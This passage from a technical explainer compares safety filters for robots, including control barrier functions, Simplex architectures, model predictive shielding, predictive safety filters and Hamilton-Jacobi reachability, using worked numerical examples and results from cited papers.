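The result can depend heavily on λ. Suppose the robot is again 3 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, with the higher-order condition, α = 1 per second and a task policy that keeps proposing zero acceleration. With λ = 1, the robot starts braking at 1.5 m/s², halfway between the task policy's command and the 3 m/s² that the condition requires. It never brakes harder, and it hits the wall at almost 1 m/s. Full braking would have stopped it 75 centimetres short. With λ = 100, the program starts with full braking.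 A high weight makes the violation smaller, but with a squared penalty the program may use a little slack even when it could have met the condition.

Slack is still useful when the state is already outside the set. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses it for boats that start too close together or that wind and currents push towards each other. It adds slack only to the constraints that make the program infeasible and penalizes it heavily, so that the boats move apart quickly. The paper calls the result a best-effort action.

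Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, use slack to diagnose infeasibility, but it is "not treated as a certificate". Their filter, which predicts motion with a model learned from data, prevented all violations in simulated tasks of balancing a pole on a cart. On simulated running and walking robots with speed limits, the program often needed slack, and the filter reduced violations only in some settings. They attribute these weaker results partly to barriers of the wrong relative degree.

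If a designer can prove in advance that the slack never exceeds some δ_max, the filter still gives a weaker guarantee that h never falls below −δ_max/α. Bounding the prediction error limited the loss of margin for the drone and its ground vehicle in a similar way. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops this kind of result for disturbances, showing that the robot stays in a set slightly larger than the original safe set. Small slack values in a log do not establish such a bound, because the slack could be larger in other runs.

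Some implementations instead solve the program without limits and then clip the result to what the motors can do. This happens to work for the wall robot, because clipping −3 m/s² gives full braking. But with more than one motor command, clipping can violate a condition that the robot could have met. Suppose a drone can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each of two axes, the barrier requires the two accelerations to add up to at least 3, and the task policy proposes 2 and −2. The smallest correction without limits gives 3.5 and −0.5. Clipping turns this into 2 and −0.5, which add up to only 1.5. A program that includes the limits would have chosen 2 and 1. Clipping the task policy's command before the correction does not solve the problem, because the correction can push the command over the limit again. Ifeanyi clips first for speed in *Closed-Form CBF Filtering with Input Saturation for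 Safe Point Robot Navigation*, and claims collision avoidance only while the correction is feasible.

The filter can also switch to a fallback, as Lin and colleagues do when they apply maximum braking after the program fails. Starting at 3 metres and 3 m/s, full braking makes the higher-order program feasible again after about 0.6 seconds. The switch is safe only if the fallback can still keep the robot safe. The designer has to show this separately, because a candidate barrier does not prove it.

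### Small corrections that add up

A filter with a valid barrier can be short-sighted without endangering the robot. It makes the smallest possible correction now, even if a slightly larger one would save much more correction later. For example, it may not correct a drone flying straight at a pillar until the drone is close and needs a violent correction, even though a slight turn at the start would have been enough.

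Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, add a learned estimate of future corrections to the program. They measure the correction in each step by ‖u − u_task‖² and train a neural network W to estimate the smallest total correction still to come from a given state, counting only actions that meet the barrier condition. The filter then has a second constraint:

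W(x(k+1)) − W(x(k)) + ‖u − u_task‖² ≤ η + δ.

If W were exact, the left side would be zero for the best available action and positive for any other, so it measures how much avoidable correction an action causes. The designer chooses the tolerance η. The slack δ applies only to this constraint, so the barrier condition stays hard. A badly trained W can therefore make the robot fly inefficiently, but the filter still accepts only actions that satisfy the barrier condition.

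In the test, a simulated drone had to pass two spherical obstacles on its way to a goal. Across 100 starting conditions not used for training or tuning, the mean total correction fell from 200.5 with the conventional filter to 101.3 with the new one, a reduction of 49.5%. Two other networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. In one run, the task policy's first command met the barrier condition, so the conventional filter left it unchanged. The new filter changed it slightly, and the total correction for that run fell from 218 to 94. The drone's smallest distance from an obstacle rose from 6 to 22 centimetres.

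A filter that planned 15 steps ahead achieved a larger reduction, 58.2%, but took 25 milliseconds per step on average. The learned filter took 3.3 milliseconds and the conventional one 0.3. All the filters brought the drone safely to its goal in every run, so the experiment shows reduced effort but no reduction in collisions. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing. W is also specific to one fixed task policy, so a team that retrains its policy would probably have to retrain W as well.

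The safety theorem assumes that every state in the set has an action that meets the barrier condition, and the simulated task does not fully satisfy this. The task's barrier is the distance to the obstacle minus 0.6 seconds times the speed of approach. A drone 1.8 metres from the first obstacle and flying straight at it along one of the horizontal axes at 3 m/s is exactly on the edge of the set. It would have to command 3.9 m/s² away from the obstacle to meet the condition under the published parameters, but the limit along that axis is 3.2 m/s². It could still stop in less than 1.5 metres. No test flight ended in a collision, but the theorem would not cover a flight that reached this state.

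### Building a barrier from a backup policy

A designer who cannot find a formula like d − v²/(2b) can compute a barrier from a backup policy. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that this helps because finding a small safe set is often much easier than proving that the whole constraint set is controlled-invariant. The backup policy then extends the small set to the policy's whole recoverable set.

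Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and let h_S be a function that is non-negative on the terminal safe set. With φ(t, x) again the state after t seconds of the backup policy, the backup barrier function is

h_B(x) = the smaller of min m(φ(t, x)) over t from 0 to T, and h_S(φ(T, x)).

The barrier function built from a backup controller is non-negative exactly on the recoverable set. For the wall robot, with full braking as the backup and a horizon long enough for it to stop, the smallest margin along the way is the distance left after stopping, so the construction gives d − v²/(2b) without anyone deriving it by hand.

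In each cycle, the filter

1. simulates the backup policy from the current state
2. calculates how a small change in the current state would shift each later point of the simulation
3. turns each of those points into a linear constraint on the present action
4. solves the quadratic program for the action closest to the task policy's command.

The backup policy's action keeps the robot in the set and is within the motors' limits, so it can serve as a feasible solution to the program, according to *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026). According to *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), this depends on suitably chosen gains, and in practice the filter can check the constraints only at separate moments along the simulated path. The designer has to allow for what happens between those moments.

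The minimum in the formula can also cause trouble, because its gradient jumps when the smallest margin moves from one moment to another. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. They show that their optimization programs are feasible and that the resulting commands are continuous and within the actuator limits. Van Wijk and colleagues, whose geofence simulation used a circling aircraft, compute the filtered command from a formula, without a solver.

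The designer still has to find a backup policy and a terminal set that fit together. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) addresses this problem for a car braking on a road that is more slippery on one side than the other. Full braking can make the car spin, so the controller has to limit the car's sideways motion while keeping the stopping distance as short as possible.

### Doing without the terminal set

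Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, use a related construction, the policy control barrier function, which needs no known terminal set. Its value is the smallest margin that the robot would ever have if it followed a fixed policy π for ever:

h_π(x) = min m(φ(t, x)) over all t ≥ 0.

As the robot follows π, past moments drop out of this minimum and no new ones enter, so h_π cannot fall. The action π would take therefore always meets the barrier condition, and h_π is valid for any π, provided h_π is smooth enough to have a gradient, though a poor policy gives a small safe set. Other researchers train a neural network to represent a barrier function, and then have to verify the network.

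Knoedler and colleagues instead simulate the policy for a limited time. They prove that the shortened version is valid if, for every state that it classifies as safe, no moment after the horizon is worse than the worst moment within it. They vary the horizon on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must stay upright and within a stretch of track. With a 5-second horizon, the function counted some unsafe states as safe and the filter let the vehicle fail. With 10 seconds, the region in which the filter kept the vehicle safe looked the same as with 30.

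The horizon needed depends on the policy. For example, when the hospital robot retreats from a faster stretcher, any simulation that ends before the collision has its smallest margin at the last moment. A designer who sees this should suspect that a longer simulation would show a smaller margin.

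## Building a filter that keeps a backup trajectory ready

In a filter based on a backup barrier, the backup policy limits the task policy's command but never drives the robot. Other filters keep a complete escape plan ready and carry it out when the proposed action fails the check. An action passes only if some plan leads from the next state to a terminal safe set, so if the model is right, an approved action always leaves the robot with a safe way to continue. The plan can come from a controller that engineers verified in advance, from a fixed fallback that the filter simulates in each cycle, or from an optimiser that searches for one.

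### Simplex

With Simplex, engineers certify two of the filter's three parts before the robot runs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes all three. The advanced controller, here the task policy, normally drives the robot. A certified baseline controller can keep the robot inside a known safety region. A certified decision module hands control to the baseline if the robot might leave that region within the next update period.

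Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. Its recoverable region contains the states in which the braking distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. In each cycle, the decision module

1. predicts the state that the task policy's action would lead to by the next cycle
2. passes the action on if that state is in the recoverable region
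3. otherwise switches to the baseline controller.

The module can make the prediction by simulating the proposed action for one cycle. If the model includes disturbances, the module has to compute every state the robot could reach in that time. Another method needs less computation because it ignores the proposed action and shrinks the region in advance by the most the state could change in one cycle.

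The method that needs less computation switches to the backup earlier. Suppose the wall robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and its control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. At 4 m/s, the shrunken region ends 4.61 metres from the wall because it allows for one cycle at full acceleration. If the task policy's action only holds the robot's speed, a module that simulates this action lets the robot continue until it is 4.4 metres from the wall.

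Online, the filter does little more than check whether a state lies in a set. The hard part is proving offline that the baseline controller keeps the robot in its region forever. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can compute a suitable controller and switching rule when the dynamics and constraints are linear, but have no direct method for nonlinear systems.

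A robot with several controllers may need them to switch together. Phan, Yang and colleagues studied a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the mission planner's baseline controller sends it back to the last power station it visited. The rule for turning back assumes that the return trip takes no more energy than the outward trip. Only the navigation system's baseline controller guarantees this, so navigation has to switch when the planner does. They proved that if the two switch together, the rover never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle.

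### Handing control back

In traditional Simplex, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. A rover whose baseline controller brakes would stop in front of the first obstacle and stay there. Neural Simplex therefore adds a rule for returning control to the task policy.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the task policy. Under the first, the module simulates the policy for a number of steps and returns control only if the policy would not trigger another switch in that time. Under the second, the module waits until the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Both rules are stricter than safety requires, since the task policy's next action only has to pass the usual check, but the extra strictness prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. While the baseline controller is in control, the system can also retrain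 the task policy using the actions the policy would have taken.

### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the baseline controller. In their version, this controller outputs a whole sequence of commands, and the decision module checks the sequence before the robot relies on it. In each cycle,

1. the task policy proposes an action
2. the baseline controller returns a sequence of commands that begins with this action
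3. the decision module simulates the sequence and tests whether it is permanently safe
4. if it is, the module stores it in place of the old sequence; otherwise, it keeps the old one
5. the robot carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module removes that command from the sequence.

A permanently safe sequence of commands keeps the robot out of the failure set while it runs, and afterwards if the robot repeats the last command forever. For a car, the sequence might end with the car parked at the side of the road.

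The safety proof requires only that the robot starts with a permanently safe sequence and that the module never accepts a sequence that isn't permanently safe. The robot then stays safe whatever the two controllers output. If a controller gets stuck in an infinite loop, or the check takes too long, the robot continues with the stored sequence.

This guarantee alone has little value, because a module that rejects everything also satisfies it. A second theorem gives three conditions under which the task policy keeps full control. Each of the policy's actions must leave a permanently safe continuation, the baseline controller must find such a continuation whenever one exists, and the module must accept every permanently safe sequence.

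### Robots in a circle and groups of F-16s

In the first case study, simulated robots start at rest around a circle and must swap sides without coming closer than 1.7 units to one another. The task policy is an optimiser that drives the robots to their targets, and the baseline controller is another optimiser that makes them leave the circle. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately made both controllers unreliable by cutting their optimisation short.

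With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe sequence at the eleventh step. The module rejected it, and the stored sequence brought all the robots out safely. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots still reached their targets. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units.

This study's test for permanent safety can accept unsafe sequences. It requires that the robots keep their distance throughout the sequence and that their straight-line paths do not cross afterwards, but robots can come too close without their paths crossing. Suppose one robot moves at 2 units per second, and another, 5 units ahead and 1 unit to the side, moves in the same direction at 1 unit per second. After five seconds they are side by side and only 1 unit apart. This may be unlikely when the robots are fanning out from a circle, but the theorem requires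 that the module never accept an unsafe sequence.

The second case study uses a better test. Groups of simulated F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle, and the baseline controller is a set of neural networks developed to avoid collisions between two aircraft. The module accepts a sequence only if, at its end, the aircraft are flying almost level and every pair has been moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft flying straight at constant speeds keep moving apart once they have started to, so this condition rules out a later approach.

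| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the neural networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The module required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the neural networks alone let them come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks were safe but caused much longer detours than Black-Box Simplex did.

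The laptop that Mehmood and colleagues used probably could not have run the 15-aircraft case in real time. Their code simulates one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, and the module makes a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulates the aircraft one after another, it can cover only about seven seconds of flight for each of the 15 between decisions, but an aircraft needs almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. For the seven robots, whose dynamics are much simpler, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about two milliseconds.

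### Model predictive shielding

In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates a fallback policy instead of asking a second controller for a plan. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced the method for robots with a known, deterministic model. In each cycle, the filter

1. predicts the next state under the task policy's action
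2. simulates the fallback from that state for up to N steps
3. approves the action if the simulation reaches the terminal safe set without entering the failure set
4. otherwise applies the fallback's action from the current state.

The last step is safe because the previous cycle's check showed that the fallback works from the current state. For the first cycle, Bastani assumes the robot starts in the terminal safe set, for example at rest.

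The filter returns control to the task policy as soon as the policy's action passes the check again, so a robot that has begun to brake need not stop completely. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) adds memory to the fallback, so the filter keeps using its current backup controller as long as that controller passes the check and sets up a new one only when it fails.

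Bastani builds the fallback from two policies. If the robot is running, the recovery policy brings it to a standstill, and the equilibrium policy then keeps it upright. The offline proof covers only the equilibrium policy and its terminal set. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the filter tests each use of it in simulation. A poor recovery policy makes the filter reject more actions but does not make it unsafe.

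Some robots, such as a cart balancing an upright pole, leave the terminal set at the slightest push. For these, Bastani computes a region around the balance point in which a simple feedback controller provably maintains balance. The proof requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems he uses a polynomial approximation, so the formal guarantee no longer holds.

The online computation grows in proportion to N, and setting N too low only makes the filter stricter. With a 0.1-second cycle, the wall robot needs 20 braking steps to stop from 4 m/s. Bastani's algorithm checks the state before each step but not after the last one, so N has to be 21. With N = 20, the filter would limit the robot to 3.8 m/s. If the simulation runs out of time, the filter can reject the action and apply the fallback.

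### Checking a longer stretch of the task policy

A shield tests what happens if the fallback starts after a single cycle. For the aircraft in front of the narrow canyon, that rules out entering, because it could not turn round inside. The gatekeeper method also tests later switching times. As Kim, Menon and colleagues describe it, the filter

1. simulates the task policy for a time T_S, followed by the fallback
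2. tries different values of T_S, starting from a maximum T_H, until it finds a trajectory that avoids failure and ends in the terminal safe set
3. lets the task policy drive for up to that long, or applies the fallback at once if no positive T_S works.

Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in other states. If T_S is fixed at one cycle, the two methods are the same.

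Suppose a robot must never stop in front of a fire exit that takes up 3 metres of a corridor. The robot drives at 2 m/s, and its fallback is to brake fully, which takes 1 metre. A shield stops the robot before the exit, because once it is less than a metre away, braking would leave it in front of the exit. Gatekeeper can simulate driving on for another 1.5 seconds and then braking, which would stop the robot just past the exit, so it lets the robot continue. If T_H is only 1 second, gatekeeper also stops the robot before the exit.

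The extra freedom depends on predicting the task policy. Halfway past the exit, braking is no longer an option, so the robot is safe only if the policy keeps driving as the simulation predicted. A learned policy might slow down in response to something the simulation did not include. To be safe in that case, the filter should store the predicted commands and replay them, as Black-Box Simplex does. A policy that uses camera images is also hard to simulate, because the filter would have to predict the images. A shield avoids this problem because it needs only the policy's latest proposed action.

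Gatekeeper needs little computation because it only simulates trajectories forward and solves no optimisation problem, according to *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025). The filter can also simulate the different switching times in parallel.

### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter searches for a plan of its own. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed it as a layer that lets any reinforcement learning algorithm run on a system with safety constraints. In each cycle, the filter solves the following problem, which Schoellig and colleagues give in this form:

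minimise ‖u₀ − u_task‖²
subject to
- x₀ = x(k)
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1
- g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, N − 1
- x_N ∈ S.

The solver chooses the sequence of actions u₀ to u_{N−1}, but the robot carries out only u₀. The first constraint starts the plan at the robot's current state, and the second makes it follow the model. The function g expresses the limits on states and actions, such as obstacles and motor limits, and S is the terminal safe set.

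The filter's objective includes only the first action of the plan. The rest of the plan can be any escape route, however uncomfortable, because the filter normally replaces it in the next cycle. If the task policy's action begins at least one acceptable plan, the filter can leave it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that allows an acceptable plan.

Offline, the designer must find S and a controller that keeps the robot inside it. The safety proof assumes this controller, a correct model and an acceptable plan at the start. Together, these assumptions imply recursive feasibility, meaning that an acceptable plan exists at every later step.

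Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding as a simulation-based variant of this filter. If the horizon is long enough, any plan that a shield accepts also satisfies the constraints above, but the optimiser can find other plans that satisfy them. Suppose the wall robot is moving at 4 m/s and is 3.5 metres from a pillar. Braking takes 4 metres, so a shield whose only fallback is braking rejects the state. A predictive safety filter with a three-second horizon can find the swerve, which takes 2.8 metres, followed by a stop in the free space beyond.

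Searching for a backup trajectory takes more computation than a one-step filter. With linear dynamics and constraints and a terminal set with flat sides, the problem is a quadratic program. With nonlinear dynamics it is usually non-convex, so a solver can get stuck at a poor solution or find none. In the drone test by Autenrieb and colleagues, planning 15 steps ahead took about 80 times as long as a one-step barrier filter.

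### Why the last plan must stay in memory

Recursive feasibility guarantees that an acceptable plan exists, but not that the solver will find it in time. Suppose the wall robot is 4.2 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, and the solver misses its deadline by one 0.1-second cycle. If the motors repeat the last command and hold the speed, the robot is 3.8 metres from the wall when the answer arrives. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. If the filter had stored the plan from the previous cycle, the robot would have started braking on time and stopped 20 centimetres short.

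A practical filter therefore

1. moves the stored plan on by one step, as in the proof of recursive feasibility
2. gives the solver this plan as a starting point, together with a deadline
3. simulates any plan that the solver returns in time and checks every constraint
4. stores the new plan if it passes, or keeps the old one if it does not
5. sends the first action of the stored plan to the motors.

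The third step matters because a solver can report success with a plan that slightly violates a constraint. The filter can repeat the procedure for as long as the solver keeps failing, in which case the wall robot would brake to a stop and wait.

A stored plan depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. A push, for example, can take the robot to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. They add a second optimisation problem with relaxed constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original problem is solvable.

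Schoellig and colleagues recommend combining linear and squared penalties on constraint relaxation. In convex problems, a large enough linear penalty ensures that the solver violates a constraint only when it cannot satisfy all of them.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Actions that pass | Work in each cycle | What the prediction has to get right | If the check fails or runs late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
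| Simplex | Those that keep the robot in the baseline controller's proven region | One short prediction and a look-up | One cycle of motion; the offline proof covers the rest | The baseline controller takes over |
| Black-Box Simplex | Those for which the baseline controller supplies a safe sequence | One run of the baseline controller and one simulation | The robot's response to a fixed sequence of commands | The robot continues with the stored sequence |
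| Model predictive shielding | Those from which one fixed fallback succeeds | One simulation | The next state and the robot's motion under the fallback | The fallback takes over |
| Gatekeeper | Those from which the fallback succeeds now or after a stretch of the task policy | One simulation for each switching time | Also the task policy's future behaviour | The last accepted trajectory continues, if the filter stored its commands |
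| Predictive safety filter | Those from which the solver finds any acceptable plan | One optimisation problem | The robot's response to the planned actions | The robot continues with the stored plan |

Simplex needs the least computation at runtime, so it suits a small onboard computer, provided engineers can foresee the operating conditions. If obstacles keep appearing in new places, a shield is probably the simplest option, because it tests the fallback against whatever the sensors currently detect. A predictive safety filter is worth the extra computation where no single fallback works everywhere.

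All five depend on the model. Unlike a stored list of commands, a fallback policy can react when the robot drifts from its predicted path. Mehmood and colleagues found that uncertainty about the robots' velocities made the set of possible positions grow over time, because fixed commands don't correct the drift. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in the shield's check, so simulating the backup policy produces a set of likely states instead of a single path.

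### A filter that samples its plans

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* replaces the solver with random sampling, which also works when the constraints are discontinuous. In each cycle, the filter predicts the next state under the task policy's action and samples several hundred command sequences starting from that state. If at least one is safe, the filter approves the action and stores the safest sequence. Otherwise, the robot executes the next command of the sequence already in memory.

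The safety result holds for all time under these conditions:

- The model is exact and has no disturbances.
- The filter draws only sequences that end in a safe controlled-invariant set.
- It knows a control law that keeps the robot in that set.
- It approves the task policy's very first action, and so begins with a safe sequence in memory.

If the safe set consists of states at rest, the horizon must exceed the time the robot needs to stop under maximum braking.

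Both published tests meet the horizon condition. In the first, a simulated robot needs 1 second to stop from its top speed of 1 m/s, and the filter looks 2 seconds ahead. In the second, vehicles at an intersection need 6.67 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, and the horizon is 67 steps, or 6.7 seconds if each step lasts 0.1 seconds as in the first test. However, the paper describes restricting the samples to sequences that end at rest only for the first test. Without that restriction, the proof would not cover the intersection test.

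Missing a safe sequence leads only to an unnecessary intervention. To keep the chance of drawing a safe sequence at or below ε whenever the filter intervenes, with confidence 1 − β, the number of samples must be at least

(2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 757 samples.

The placement of the samples matters more than their number. The usual method draws them around a single best guess. The new filter keeps 12 guesses that repel one another, so it can explore routes on both sides of an obstacle at once. In a map with 757 samples per position, the new filter intervened at 4,672 positions, compared with 5,730 for the usual method. With ten times as many samples, the new filter still intervened at 4,549. In one run, the robot reached its goal with the new sampling method but deadlocked with the usual one.

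At the intersection, the task policy was a transformer trained by offline reinforcement learning. Without the filter, it caused collisions in 4 of 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter eliminated these collisions, intervening in 8, 21 and 38 cases respectively. With five vehicles, 23 of the 38 interventions were in cases that would have ended safely without it. The paper gives no computing times, so it is unclear whether the filter could run fast enough for a real vehicle.

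### Rebuilding the safe region while the robot drives

A Simplex region must be safe under every condition the designer foresees, which can make it small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute many regions in advance and combine the relevant ones at runtime. Their example is a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its backup controllers steer towards a point further along the path, and the states from which they can recover depend on how sharply the path bends.

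Before deployment, a program divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range and each backup controller, it computes which combinations of sideways and heading error the controller can provably correct without going over the 1-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module

1. estimates which curvatures the path will have during a possible recovery
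2. for each backup controller, keeps only the states that are safe for all those curvatures
3. predicts where the task policy's command will take the robot
4. approves the command if at least one backup controller can recover from there, and remembers the fastest such controller
5. otherwise switches to the controller it remembered from the previous cycle.

During a recovery, the module can switch to a faster backup controller once the robot reaches a state that this controller can handle. The module returns control to the task policy when the robot is close to the path again.

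Over 81,749 decisions on the robot's computer, the lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one cycle ahead was enough. Jäger and colleagues reversed the task policy's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With two backup controllers, the task policy could drive an average of 44 centimetres from the path before the module took over, compared with 41 and 39 centimetres with either one alone.

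The same check failed on the real robot and in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise. Jäger and colleagues then made the module predict further ahead. The table gives their results on circular paths with injected faults.

| Prediction time | Largest deviation in the realistic simulation | Largest deviation on the robot | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
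| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 interventions |

The proof is correct for its model, which assumes that the robot reaches any commanded speed and turning rate instantly. The real robot takes time to respond and its wheels slip, so by the time the module switched, the robot often could no longer recover. A longer prediction makes the module switch earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by experiment, and the proof does not cover it. They suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline analysis instead.

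All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred with two backup controllers, and there were none with either controller alone. In the runs that Jäger and colleagues examined, the robot left the permitted area after switching directly to the faster controller partway through a recovery.

The runtime region also depends on the curvature estimate, which the module gets by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Sensor noise triggers needless interventions when the fit uses few points, but with many points the module can underestimate a sharp bend and approve a command from which no backup controller can recover.

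In the final test, the task policy was a neural network trained on human driving, and the module predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. The robot drove an urban track three times and stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The module intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track, which Jäger and colleagues excluded.

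## Computing or learning the set of states that can stay safe

Filters built on a fixed fallback or a hand-derived barrier usually keep the robot within only part of the viability kernel. With a model of the robot and enough computing power, an engineer can calculate the kernel itself. When the robot has too many state variables for this calculation, researchers train neural networks to approximate the kernel. Depending on the network's errors, the filter may then admit a state from which the robot cannot stay safe.

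### Working backwards from failure

The direct calculation is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial, traces it to the theory of differential games. The two players are the controller, which acts to keep the robot out of the failure set, and the disturbance, which acts to force it in. Hsu and colleagues explain how to turn this win-or-lose game into one whose score is the smallest safety margin the robot ever has.

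Let g(x) be the margin in state x, negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. The calculation starts with V₀ = g and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) }.

The inner minimum gives the worst case over disturbances d for each action u, and the maximum selects the action with the best worst case. Vₖ(x) is therefore the smallest margin over the next k steps under the best actions and the worst disturbances. The states with Vₖ(x) ≥ 0 form the finite-horizon viable set, which shrinks towards the kernel as k grows. Hsu and colleagues note that the values typically stop changing after finitely many steps.

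The wall robot's states fit on a small grid if it acts once a second, its speed is 0, 2 or 4 m/s, and its distance from the wall is a whole number of metres. It can brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s² up to 4 m/s. One second of braking takes it from 4 to 2 m/s over 3 metres, or from 2 m/s to rest over 1 metre. The margin g is the distance to the wall, and there is no disturbance for now.

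If the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, braking brings it to the wall at 2 m/s, where V₀ is 0. Holding its speed would put it a metre beyond the wall's surface, where V₀ is −1. The better result is 0, so V₁ is the smaller of 3 and 0, which is 0. The cell at the wall with a speed of 2 m/s has a V₁ of −1, because braking from there carries the robot another metre. In the next round, V₂ at 3 metres and 4 m/s is therefore −1.

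| Distance and speed | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m, 4 m/s | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 m, 4 m/s | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m, 4 m/s | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 m, 2 m/s | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 m, 2 m/s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m, at rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot at 3 metres and 4 m/s still counts as safe after one round, because it can avoid the wall for one more second, but not after two. The third round changes nothing, so the calculation ends. The safe cells are those in front of the wall where the robot has room to stop, which takes 4 metres at 4 m/s, 1 metre at 2 m/s, and no distance at rest.

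The finished function V also gives the best safety action, the u that maximises the worst-case value of the next state. A switching filter passes the task policy's action if the worst-case value of the state it leads to is at least zero, and otherwise applies the best safety action. At 8 metres and 4 m/s, holding the speed leads to 4 metres, where V is 0, so the filter allows it even though braking would lead to a higher value. At 7 metres, holding the speed leads to 3 metres, where V is −1, so the filter brakes. Hsu and colleagues add that if V is smooth enough, it is a valid control barrier function for the whole kernel, so an engineer can replace the abrupt switch with a minimal correction.

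Suppose the floor is slippery and can carry the robot up to 1 metre further in any second that it is moving. The same recursion, with the worst slip at every step, moves the edge of the kernel from 4 to 6 metres at 4 m/s, and from 1 to 2 metres at 2 m/s.

### Why grids stop at about six variables

The calculation visits every cell of the grid in every round, and each added state variable multiplies the number of cells. This growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that with 101 values per variable, the grid grows from 10,201 cells for two variables to more than 10⁸ for four. With six variables, storing one eight-byte number per cell would take about 8.5 terabytes. A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, so its grid would have more than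 10²⁴ cells.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives the same practical limit as Hsu and colleagues, six variables. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) classes systems with more than five variables as high-dimensional.

Below that limit, faster hardware has made it possible to compute some safe sets in milliseconds. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that recomputes a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second on a workstation. A four-variable problem with 31 values per variable, or about 920,000 cells, takes 16 milliseconds. A robot could therefore update its safe set when a change in the wind or the floor makes the one computed before the mission out of date.

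The limit on the number of variables hardly changes. If the time per cell stayed the same, a grid of six variables with 31 values each would take about 15 seconds to compute, and a grid of twelve would take more than 400 years.

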